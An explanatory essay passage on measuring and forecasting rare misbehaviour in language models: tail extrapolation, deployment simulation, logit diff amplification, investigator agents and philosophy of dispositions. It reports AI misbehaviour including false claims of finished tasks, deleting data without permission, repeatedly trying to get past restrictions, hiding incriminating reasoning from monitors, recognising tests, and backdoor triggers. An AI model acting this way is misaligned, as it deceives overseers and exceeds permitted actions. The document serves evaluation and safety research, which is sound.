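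| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. The forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For the average error to reach 1.7, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger test sets helped, and forecasts that extrapolated from about 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. The method provides no estimate of its own uncertainty, so the developer of a new model wouldn't know whether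 a particular forecast was accurate.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. The straight-line forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the baseline. Even a tester who knew Q(n) exactly would see the worst of n prompts exceed it 63 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for repeated sampling. Compared with that figure, rather than the 50 percent that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method, the forecast leans clearly toward overestimating. They also found that the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further. Downward curvature in the true tail would produce this pattern, because a straight line would rise increasingly far above it.

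Most of the misuse tests counted only one exact sentence or one keyword within it, which is a narrower measure than misuse. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. It drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. However, that is too few answers per prompt to learn much about very rare behavior.

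The second experiment concerned power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere. It used 107 questions with two possible answers each and 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. In one question, the model chooses whether it would rather analyze data for a government agency's existing policies or create new policies. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the answer labeled misaligned.

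The average error in the worst-query risk was 0.05 on the ordinary probability scale, against 0.12 for the baseline. That average includes easy cases in which the test had already found a system prompt that made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Only the other cases call for a forecast, and in those the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The results show that the tail of a set of probabilities can be predictable even when nobody is trying to provoke the model. Because the test was a questionnaire, it didn't measure how often a model will seek power in practice.

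Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on that graph as the longest forecast they checked.

### Replaying real conversations

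All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same source. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Deployment Simulation, meant to make that assumption nearly true. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next answer, and a judge model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The share of answers that the judge flags serves directly as the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations with the new model to measure how accurate the forecast was.

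The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the standard test did so in 7 (54 percent), which is close to chance. The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, where Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the standard test in 16.

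Three of the standard test's six wrong predictions involved extremist content. The test had found no such failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change, while the real rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly all three times, but from little evidence. The researchers had sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so their forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 would correspond to two or three flagged answers.

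The GPT-5.4 data did not support the team's preregistered hypothesis that Deployment Simulation would be more accurate than assuming the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Before release, a developer can't tell which categories will change. Still, a forecast that never predicts change can't warn of one, so a method that does well mainly when rates change is useful even if it is slightly less accurate when they don't.

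Most of the forecast rates were close. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

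To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in rates had to come from the simulator or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The result suggests that better engineering could fix the worst errors, and that the conversations changed little between these releases.

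Agents are harder to simulate because their answers depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Running an untested model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier tool use. When the second model had all of these aids, another model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the 50 percent expected from guessing.

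OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI simulated its own programmers using the model and found serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, more often than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This was an easier test than a true forecast, because some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from a late version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulator in the meantime.

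OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, reports that GPT-6 Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The judge looked for misbehavior in the model's written reasoning, but the same report finds that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore come from misbehavior being harder to detect.

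### The rarest behavior a simulation can measure

Deployment Simulation samples one answer per conversation and counts how often a behavior appears, so the sample size limits how rare a behavior it can measure. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the method can't measure behavior that occurs once in a million messages.

Noticing a new kind of misbehavior takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues used auditing software to look for unknown kinds in a sample of about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that the software would catch any behavior that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds at once, they calculated that the audit should detect any behavior with a rate above about 1 in 35,000, the rate at which a behavior would appear 20 times in the sample on average. By the same reasoning,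 an audit of 200,000 simulated answers before a release could reliably detect only behaviors with rates above about 1 in 10,000.

Little evidence so far supports the assumption about the software. The main evidence is that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. But the researchers ran the audit after the release, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

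Detecting a behavior that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many sampled conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including. They suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias, which is the idea behind importance sampling. Another option would be to estimate an elicitation probability for each replayed conversation, fit a line through the highest ones and extend it to estimate risks too rare to appear in the sample. This would keep the prompts realistic but require many more answers per conversation.

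### When users and uses change

Replayed conversations show how people used the previous model. For the GPT-5 series, this predicted use of the next model well, but these models were similar products released a few months apart. Even within that period, Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

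The forecasts were less accurate when the team replayed 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64 percent of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst for the kinds of use that had changed most since WildChat was collected, especially technical work and agents. WildChat is still valuable to outside researchers, who can't see a company's private conversations.

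Users who try to provoke a behavior are a more serious problem for both methods, because they make rare prompts common. In the worked example, the prompt at the one-in-100,000 level led to a false report with a probability of 0.017. If people copied that prompt until it made up one in a thousand requests, the average rate of false reports would rise from 1.3 to about 18 in a million, with no change in the model. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against changes in the mix of prompts or against people who adjust their attempts to the model's replies. They propose updating the forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far to track how close the model is to the behavior. This would pick up gradual changes, but a prompt that spreads in a day could become common before the forecasts are updated.

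A new kind of use can lead to failures that no earlier conversation would have revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept trying to get past restrictions that had made earlier models give up, and its actions sometimes looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence. Existing tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model until it had built new tests and stronger monitoring. Sampling a million answers to shorter tasks would probably not have helped, because the misbehavior depended on the model having hours to keep trying.

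### Models that recognize a test

A test can also fail to match deployment because the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. The elicitation probability measured in the test may then differ from the one in deployment, which the developer cares about.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 99 to 100 percent of sessions from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Many of the mislabeled real conversations were from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

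A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. Metagaming appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of simulated ones, but in 62 percent of sessions from a set of tests for scheming and 76 percent from a set of tests for cheating. Basing a test on real conversations clearly hides that it is a test much better than inventing a scenario does.

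For rare behavior, though, similar averages aren't quite enough to show that tests predict deployment. A rate of 0.12 percent is 120 conversations in 100,000, far more than the handful per 100,000 that contain the rarest kinds of misbehavior in the study. The two groups might overlap, since an opportunity to misbehave might also make a model suspect a test. If the model behaved differently in those few conversations, the overall figures would hardly change.

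A more recent study by OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates were off. The researchers think the gap depends partly on what a model takes the test to be about. A developer therefore can't correct a test result by adding a safety margin for test recognition, because the rate of bad behavior in a test can be too high as well as too low.

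Simulated deployments may also become easier to recognize as models improve. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in made-up tool responses can show a model that it is in a simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting them. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42 percent of the time. The rate was 49.5 percent in the earlier test with GPT-5.4, although the two tests were not identical.

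## Do these techniques question the model or change it?

Deployment Simulation tries to keep the model and its circumstances as they are in public use. Most methods for finding rare behavior instead change something so that the behavior shows up sooner. A tester who changes too much may end up studying a different model. The table orders the techniques by what the tester changes.

| What the tester alters | Technique | What a single output is |
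|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeated sampling | An ordinary answer |
| Which answer to keep | Best-of-N sampling | An ordinary answer, but an unrepresentative one |
| The sampling rule | Changing the temperature | A draw from the same logits with different odds |
| The logits | Mixing two models | A joint product of both models |
| The activations | Steering | The answer of a model in an altered internal state |
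| The weights | Fine-tuning | The answer of a retrained model |

Repeated sampling produces each answer as often as a user with the same prompt and settings would get it. Best-of-N sampling draws answers at the same rates, but the tester then selects which one to keep, so that answer is unrepresentative. The techniques from the third row down change how often the model produces each answer.

A model and its steered or retrained version can be usefully compared by how probable a behavior is under each, counting all the ways the behavior could be worded. The mere possibility that the original could have produced an output doesn't show that the output still belongs to it. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without truncation the original could produce any text, including a page of random letters and everything the altered version writes.

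The rows of the table also overlap. Suppose a tester averages a model's logits with those of a second "model" that gives every token the same logit. The constant cancels in the softmax and leaves the original logits divided by two, which is what a temperature of 2 does. Steering typically adds a fixed vector to the activations, and a programmer could get the same answers by storing that vector in the model as a bias, which is one of its weights. Halving the weights of the final layer, which computes the logits, gives a model that behaves at T = 1 as the old one did at T = 2. So where a tester intervenes doesn't settle whether the original model is still answering. Three rules for deciding this seem worth testing.

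### Only deployment settings count

The strictest rule counts only rollouts at deployment settings, meaning the temperature, system prompt, tools and safeguards with which the public uses the model. The rule is appealing because these rollouts are what users get, so nobody has to argue about whether the result carries over. If the bookkeeping service runs at T = 1, the rule excludes a false report produced at T = 1.5, because no customer uses the service at that temperature.

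But the temperature is itself a deployment choice. Suppose the company raises its bookkeeping assistant's temperature from 0.7 to 1. By the arithmetic for a behavior that needs two rare tokens, the rate of false reports rises from one in 370 million to one in a million. The weights stay the same, and nothing in them makes either rate the model's real tendency.

T = 1 has some claim to be the natural setting, because in the first stage of training developers adjust the model so that its probabilities at T = 1 fit a huge collection of text. But later training rewards whole answers, and developers then recommend whatever temperature works well. The example of the halved final layer also weakens the claim, because halving the layer moves the same behavior from T = 2 to T = 1 without changing any probabilities. T = 1 is a convenient reference point for comparing models, but I doubt it is more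 than that.

A better reply treats temperature as one of the circumstances of a test, like the prompt, instead of looking for the model's own setting. Propensity is the likelihood of a behavior in given circumstances, so it can differ at each temperature. A car's stopping distance likewise depends on its speed, and drivers want the figures for the speeds at which people drive. Similarly, a tester can report a rate for each temperature in common use and ignore settings at which nobody runs the model.

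A test needs to match more than the temperature to reflect deployment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the test environment for 23 language models in 11 environments, to see which ones affected unsanctioned behavior. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones contributed about equally to explaining what the models did, so details with no strategic meaning can matter as much as the ones a tester would think to copy.

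### Only the weights matter

Under a looser rule, the model is its weights, and everything else is part of the situation in which it is tested. Changing the temperature, rewriting the prompt and steering then all count as ways of questioning the model, and only fine-tuning counts as changing it.

Counting every technique that leaves the weights unchanged as questioning the model is too permissive. A prompt that tells the model to copy out a false report word for word doesn't change the weights, but the copy shows only that the model follows instructions. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes a discussion of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful content, although people who got round its safeguards showed that it could. The discussion still describes GPT-3.5 as having a propensity not to produce such content. Steering raises a similar doubt. Angell and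 colleagues build their steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, so the push toward harmful answers comes from examples the testers chose.

The rule also excludes experiments arbitrarily. It would allow an experiment in which a program adds the steering vector while the model runs, but not one in which the programmer has saved the same vector as a bias, even though both versions give the same answers with the same probabilities.

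### Any change the tester can undo

The third rule concerns what the tester does with the rollouts afterwards. It allows any manipulation, provided the tester knows how it changes the probabilities and can reverse the effect. The tester does this with importance weights, which depend only on how probable each rollout is under the original model and under the proposal model, so it doesn't matter how the proposal model was made. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering, and the same formula applies to all three.

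Suppose a tester used steering to make the proposal model in the earlier bookkeeping example. About 500 of its 1,000 rollouts were false reports, and their weights gave a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model. Without the weights, the same rollouts give a rate of 50 percent, which is 50,000 times higher and true only of the steered model.

The weights correct the total, but not a single false report that the tester prints in a paper as an example of what the model does. A reader can't tell that the report counts for only about 1/50,000 of an ordinary rollout, and the steering may have affected its wording. A tester who wants a representative example can pick one of the 500 at random, with probability proportional to weight. If the proposal model covers all the forms of false report well, the pick will resemble a random false report from the original model.

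This rule does not follow the order of the table. Retraining the model's weights is acceptable, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, provided the tester has the token probabilities of both models. Raising the temperature is also acceptable, because the hits can be reweighted. In the two-token example, each hit at T = 1.5 counts as about a hundredth of a hit at T = 1. But top-p truncation, which many services apply routinely, can make a proposal model unusable, because no reweighting can restore an answer that the filter has removed. A best-of-N result is also useless for estimating a rate if the tester has kept no record of the other answers.

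The weights can undo these changes only on average, over many tests. When a proposal model neglects one form of the behavior, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage, the correction is valid in principle, but the corrected estimate is far too low in almost every test. The weights also undo only changes to how the model answers a fixed prompt. If the tester also searched for the prompt, the weights can't be used to estimate how often a user would send it.

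This is still the best of the three rules for measuring rates. The tester also has to choose which rate to measure, and the rate under deployment settings is usually the sensible choice.

### Exaggerating what training changed

Testers often don't know which behavior to look for, let alone its rate. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes a method for that situation, now also called logit diff amplification. It needs two versions of a model, from before and after some stage of training. At each token, the software computes both sets of logits and samples from

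amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

where α is a positive number. This is the kind of blend used in Logit Path Extrapolation, pushed past the trained model instead of stopping short of it. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

If training made a token ten times more likely, an α of 0.3 roughly doubles its probability again, before rescaling. Ten such tokens in one answer make that answer about 1,000 times more likely. The tester doesn't have to specify the behavior, because the method exaggerates whatever the training changed.

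Goodfire tried it in three settings.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5 percent was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5 percent of a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first row shows harmful answers to a question about an unhappy marriage, which has nothing to do with medicine. When narrow training causes harmful behavior on unrelated topics, it is called emergent misalignment. Amplification made the harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common across different proportions of bad advice, and it helped most when little of the data was bad.

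In the third row, developers had trained the model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Amplification let testers who didn't know the marker find the phrase. It worked because the model occasionally produced the phrase without the marker, and Goodfire points out that this wouldn't happen with a perfectly hidden behavior.

The OLMo result is the most interesting for deciding what counts as the model's behavior. The training run rewarded answers that a program could check. By the end of the run, the model complied with a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in 1 of 100 rollouts. After 5 percent of the run, ordinary sampling produced no compliance, while the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 rollouts. A tester who accepted only ordinary settings would have missed an early sign of a real change. But the 1 in 25 rate did not match the model's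 rate at that point or at the end of training. Goodfire describes the method as a way to ask what would happen if the change had gone further in the same direction, and nobody had trained a model that far.

The sampling settings complicate the comparison. In the first two experiments, both the ordinary and the amplified rollouts used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. If the refusal's opening token had a probability above 0.95, the top-p filter excluded every other opening, and the 50,000 refusals are weak evidence of how the model would behave without the filter. Amplification could have made a compliant opening likely enough to pass the filter.

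A larger α also makes the text less coherent, and the right value depends on how much the two models differ. The OLMo experiment used an α of 20 because the two versions hardly differed so early in the run, whereas 0.3 was enough for the medical models.

Goodfire states that the method detects behavior but would overestimate its prevalence. This limit comes from leaving out the importance weights. The software has the probability of each answer under both the trained model and the amplified one, so a tester could treat the amplified one as a proposal model and reweight its answers, as long as truncation hadn't removed any that the trained model can give. The weights might vary too much to be useful, particularly at an α of 20.

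Later papers apply the same subtraction in other settings. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses amplified logit differences to audit fine-tuned models. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies the difference between outputs that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning, so the contrast comes from the context rather than from a stage of training.

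### Searching for prompts with the propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searches for realistic prompts that bring out a given behavior, without changing the tested model. It uses reinforcement learning to train other models, called investigator agents, to write the prompts. A judge scores the tested model's answers, and the agent earns a reward for high scores. *Oversight Assistants*, an essay by one of the lab's founders, explains that this suits automation because prompts that elicit bad behavior are hard to find, but the answers are much easier to check. The lab's searches have covered more than 40 million tokens of input.

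When a behavior is rare, such an agent has almost nothing to learn from. If one prompt leads to a false report once in ten million rollouts and a reworded version does so once in 100,000, the reworded version is a hundred times better for the agent's purpose, but a few dozen rollouts of each will almost certainly all earn zero reward. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes Transluce's remedy, the propensity bound (PRBO). A separate proposal model supplies the answers, and a calculation turns them into a smoother reward that is also a mathematical lower bound on how likely the behavior is.

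Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, gives the general form of such a bound. Let R(o) be the judge's score for an answer, between 0 and 1, and let P and Q be the original and proposal models, as before. Then

ln(average score of P's answers) ≥ average over Q's answers of [ln R(o) + ln P(o) − ln Q(o)]

The bookkeeping model makes a bare false claim once in a million rollouts and invents a total nine times in a million. If the proposal model produces only false reports, half of each form, and every one scores 1, the importance weights are 0.000002 and 0.000018. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives a lower bound of 0.000006, compared with the true rate of 0.00001. If the proposal model produced only the bare claim, the bound would fall to 0.000001, which is a tenth of the true rate but still a correct lower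 bound. With few rollouts, the computed figure can come out too high by chance, but leaving out a form of the behavior can only lower the true bound.

R can be a graded score, so the bound covers how strongly the answers show the behavior as well as how often. 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page *3b1b Talent*, which carries Transluce's summary of the work, lists open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families among those tested. The agents found previously unknown behavior, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to prompts that seemed ordinary.

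The bound applies to the prompts that the agent found. As Schwettmann says, these techniques show which situations might bring out a behavior, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. To estimate that, Transluce uses real user data where it is available and simulated users otherwise.

### Finding a behavior is not measuring its rate

Jones and colleagues warn that a search by optimization can find instances of a behavior that are too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss behavior that matters if it covers the wrong kind of input or stops at a poor solution.

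Suppose one prompt produces a false report in half of rollouts, but only one request in a trillion resembles it. Another produces a false report once in 10,000 rollouts, and one request in 1,000 resembles it. The second causes 200,000 times as many false reports in actual use, but a search that maximizes the probability of eliciting a false report will return the first.

Restricting the search to plausible prompts narrows the gap between finding a behavior and measuring how often it occurs. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, object that optimizing prompts yields strings that real users are unlikely to type. They search instead for categories of request, described in plain language, that are general enough to turn up in real use. Some gap remains, because a plausible category can still be uncommon.

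Transluce's later work separates searching for a behavior from measuring how often it occurs. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) first searched six open models and found more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behavior. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The team then grouped similar prompts and drew many new answers from the unaltered models to estimate how often each behavior appears. Some appear in about 1 percent of answers and others consistently.

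The new answers matter because a search keeps prompts that did well partly by luck. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 percent, about four will produce at least two hits and appear to have a rate of at least 20 percent. New answers to those four prompts would bring the measured rate back to about 1 percent. They would not correct a faulty judge, and searches are good at finding faults in judges. In Chowdhury and colleagues' project, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, so people reviewed what the search had found and the team revised the judge's instructions until it consistently agreed with the reviewers.

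Researchers can also use measurements to direct a search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write test prompts, given a fixed budget that allowed many prompts from one or few from the other. Their choice was right in 63 percent of 223 settings, while always making the more common choice would have been right in 54 percent. When the highest elicitation probability reached with one model's prompts was more than 100 times that reached with the other's, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

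## Is a behavior shown once in a million samples one of the model's values?

A tester can measure a behavior's rate accurately without knowing whether the behavior reflects something the model values. Valuing honesty, for example, roughly means caring about it in a lasting way that guides choices across many situations. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can care about anything. This section asks only whether one output in a million could be enough to show one of a model's values, if the model has any.

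### Every text is possible

Being able to express a value isn't enough for a model to hold it, even though all the model's outputs come from its own probabilities. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without truncation every text of finite length has some probability, a property called full support. The bookkeeping model can therefore write an honest report, a false one, a speech in praise of fraud and a speech against it. If a nonzero probability were enough, this model and every other language model would hold every value and its opposite.

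Truncation doesn't make nonzero probability a good test of what a model values. A top-p filter sets some probabilities to zero, and software rounds the smallest ones to zero even without a filter. But it would be odd if a company could change its model's values by switching on a filter or storing numbers with more digits.

Softmax gives every possible output a nonzero probability, which shows only that a nonzero probability isn't enough to make a behavior one of the model's values. One in a million is far above the minimum that softmax guarantees. If each of the 20 tokens in a string of gibberish has a probability of one in 100 million, the string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰. A false report with a probability of 10⁻⁶ reflects something the model has learned, though that may be only how people write false reports.

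Philosophers have long debated what makes a glass fragile when nobody has ever struck it. Dispositions like this are simpler than values, so accounts of them can help show what else a value requires. Philosophers wrote these accounts about glasses, wires and people, so the conclusions below about the bookkeeping model are inferences from them.

### What would the model do?

On the simplest account of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus. For example, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces this account to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine.

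Suppose the bookkeeping prompt leads to a false report once in a million rollouts. Given the prompt, the model would almost certainly not report falsely, so on this analysis it has no disposition to do so. But the analysis may also imply that the model has no disposition to report honestly. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek considers a glass with a 10 percent chance of surviving a blow. The glass is plainly fragile, but Hájek argues that it is false to say it *would* break, because it might not. By the same reasoning, it is false that the bookkeeping model would report honestly, because it might not. Hájek calls dispositions "minkish" if they might not show themselves when the stimulus comes, and suspects that most real dispositions are like this.

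The simple analysis also gives strange results when a rollout does show the behavior. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, "if A happened, B would happen" is true whenever A and B both in fact happen. The model would then count as disposed to report falsely during the one rollout in which it did so, but not during the next, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

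C. B. Martin raised a different problem in 1994. He imagined a dead wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until then. A reversed device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire's disposition disappears just when someone tests for it. Other philosophers, including Mark Johnston in 1992, described cases in which the disposition survives the test but something blocks its effect, such as packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

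In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis tried to repair the analysis by appealing to the object's internal properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking, provided the glass kept that property long enough. In a language model, the obvious candidate for this property is the weights. They stay fixed while the model answers, so nothing like an electro-fink can change them during a test. But blocking is common. An output filter that stops false reports from reaching customers works like packing material around a glass, so finding no false reports after the filter is little evidence about the model itself.

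Hájek doubts that Martin's cases refute the simple analysis, because what a thing is disposed to do depends on its surroundings. A match is disposed to light in a kitchen but not in a vacuum. On that view, the model has different dispositions with and without the filter, so a tester has to specify which case a rate describes.

Lewis's repair doesn't help with the one false report in a million. As Hájek points out, a cause has to have an effect, so if a glass happens to survive a blow, nothing caused it to break. Likewise, the weights and the prompt didn't cause a false report in the 999,999 honest rollouts. An account of dispositions that covers language models has to allow for chance.

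### How large a share of cases is enough?

A tester could try to remove chance by treating the random seed as part of the stimulus. If the software repeats its calculations exactly, the same prompt and seed always give the same answer. Suppose one seed in a million produces a false report. The model would then report falsely whenever it received that prompt with that seed. Does that mean it has a disposition to deceive?

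Manley and Wasserman (2008) reply to this kind of move in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. As Vetter recounts in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, they imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile, even though it would certainly break in that fall. By contrast, a delicate crystal glass that survives one very specific fall is still fragile. They conclude that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. The bookkeeping model, with one bad seed in a million, resembles the concrete block.

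Vetter found a gap in this account. Suppose a plate has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. There is no kind of fall in which it would definitely break, so a count of such falls comes to zero, yet the plate is clearly fragile. Vetter instead counts complete possible situations, including how the chance event turns out. For a single prompt at fixed settings, this is close to what a tester already does. The possible situations are the possible rollouts, and the proportion that show the behavior is the elicitation probability.

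The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a serious difficulty with proportions of this kind. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and no agreed way to say what share of them break it. A tester avoids this difficulty with a single prompt, because the model assigns a probability to each rollout, but faces it again when asking about all the prompts the model might receive.

Manley and Wasserman originally took a "suitable proportion" of cases to mean most of them, but later left the threshold to context. Hájek gives two examples of how low it might go. When we compare rattlesnakes with more docile snakes, we can truly say that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, even if they attack less than half the time. We also call uranium-238 radioactive, although its half-life is about 4.5 billion years and a given atom has roughly a one in 6.4 billion chance of decaying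 within a year. Hájek concedes that this second example is easier to dispute, and treats the atom as having a weak disposition to decay at any given time and a strong disposition not to.

This is a sensible way to describe the bookkeeping model too. It has a very weak disposition to report falsely and a very strong one to report honestly. It is a thousand times more disposed to report falsely than a model that does so once in a billion rollouts. But even a stable and precisely measured rate only establishes a disposition, and most dispositions aren't values. Uranium, for example, is disposed to decay, but nobody thinks it values decay.

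### Habits and their exceptions

Michael Fara's account uses habits instead of proportions. Fara (2005), in *Dispositions and habituals*, starts by observing that wood disposed to burn when heated doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, explains Fara's proposal that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus if some internal property makes it true that the object responds when the stimulus comes. The sentence "Mary smokes when she gets home from work" also describes a habit, and it remains true if Mary skips an evening. Such sentences can be true despite exceptions, as long as every exception is permissible.

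"The bookkeeping model reports honestly" describes a habit, just as "Mary smokes" does. One false report in a million checks doesn't show that the model lacks this habit, much less that it has a habit of reporting falsely.

A behavior can be rare because it has few occasions to occur, or because it seldom occurs when it could. Another of Fara's example sentences, "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica," can be true in an office that has never received a letter from Antarctica, because it describes Mary's job if one arrives. So a habit can exist with hardly any occasions to show it, but it is much harder to make sense of a habit that appears on only one of a million occasions.

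Yli-Vakkuri objects that Fara's account amounts to saying that the object would respond if other things were equal, without specifying which other things. The objection applies here because someone who classifies the false report as a permissible exception to the model's honesty has already decided that the report isn't a sign of something else. Fara's account describes the form a verdict should take, but reaching one requires a separate reason for excusing the false report.

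### Matching a whole profile

Values are more like beliefs and character traits than like fragility. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel argues that a person believes something if their dispositions match, closely enough and in the right respects, the cluster that people associate with that belief. A woman who believes there is beer in her fridge tends to say so when asked, to look there when she wants one and to be surprised if there is none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013) extends the account to attitudes in general, which should include valuing honesty.

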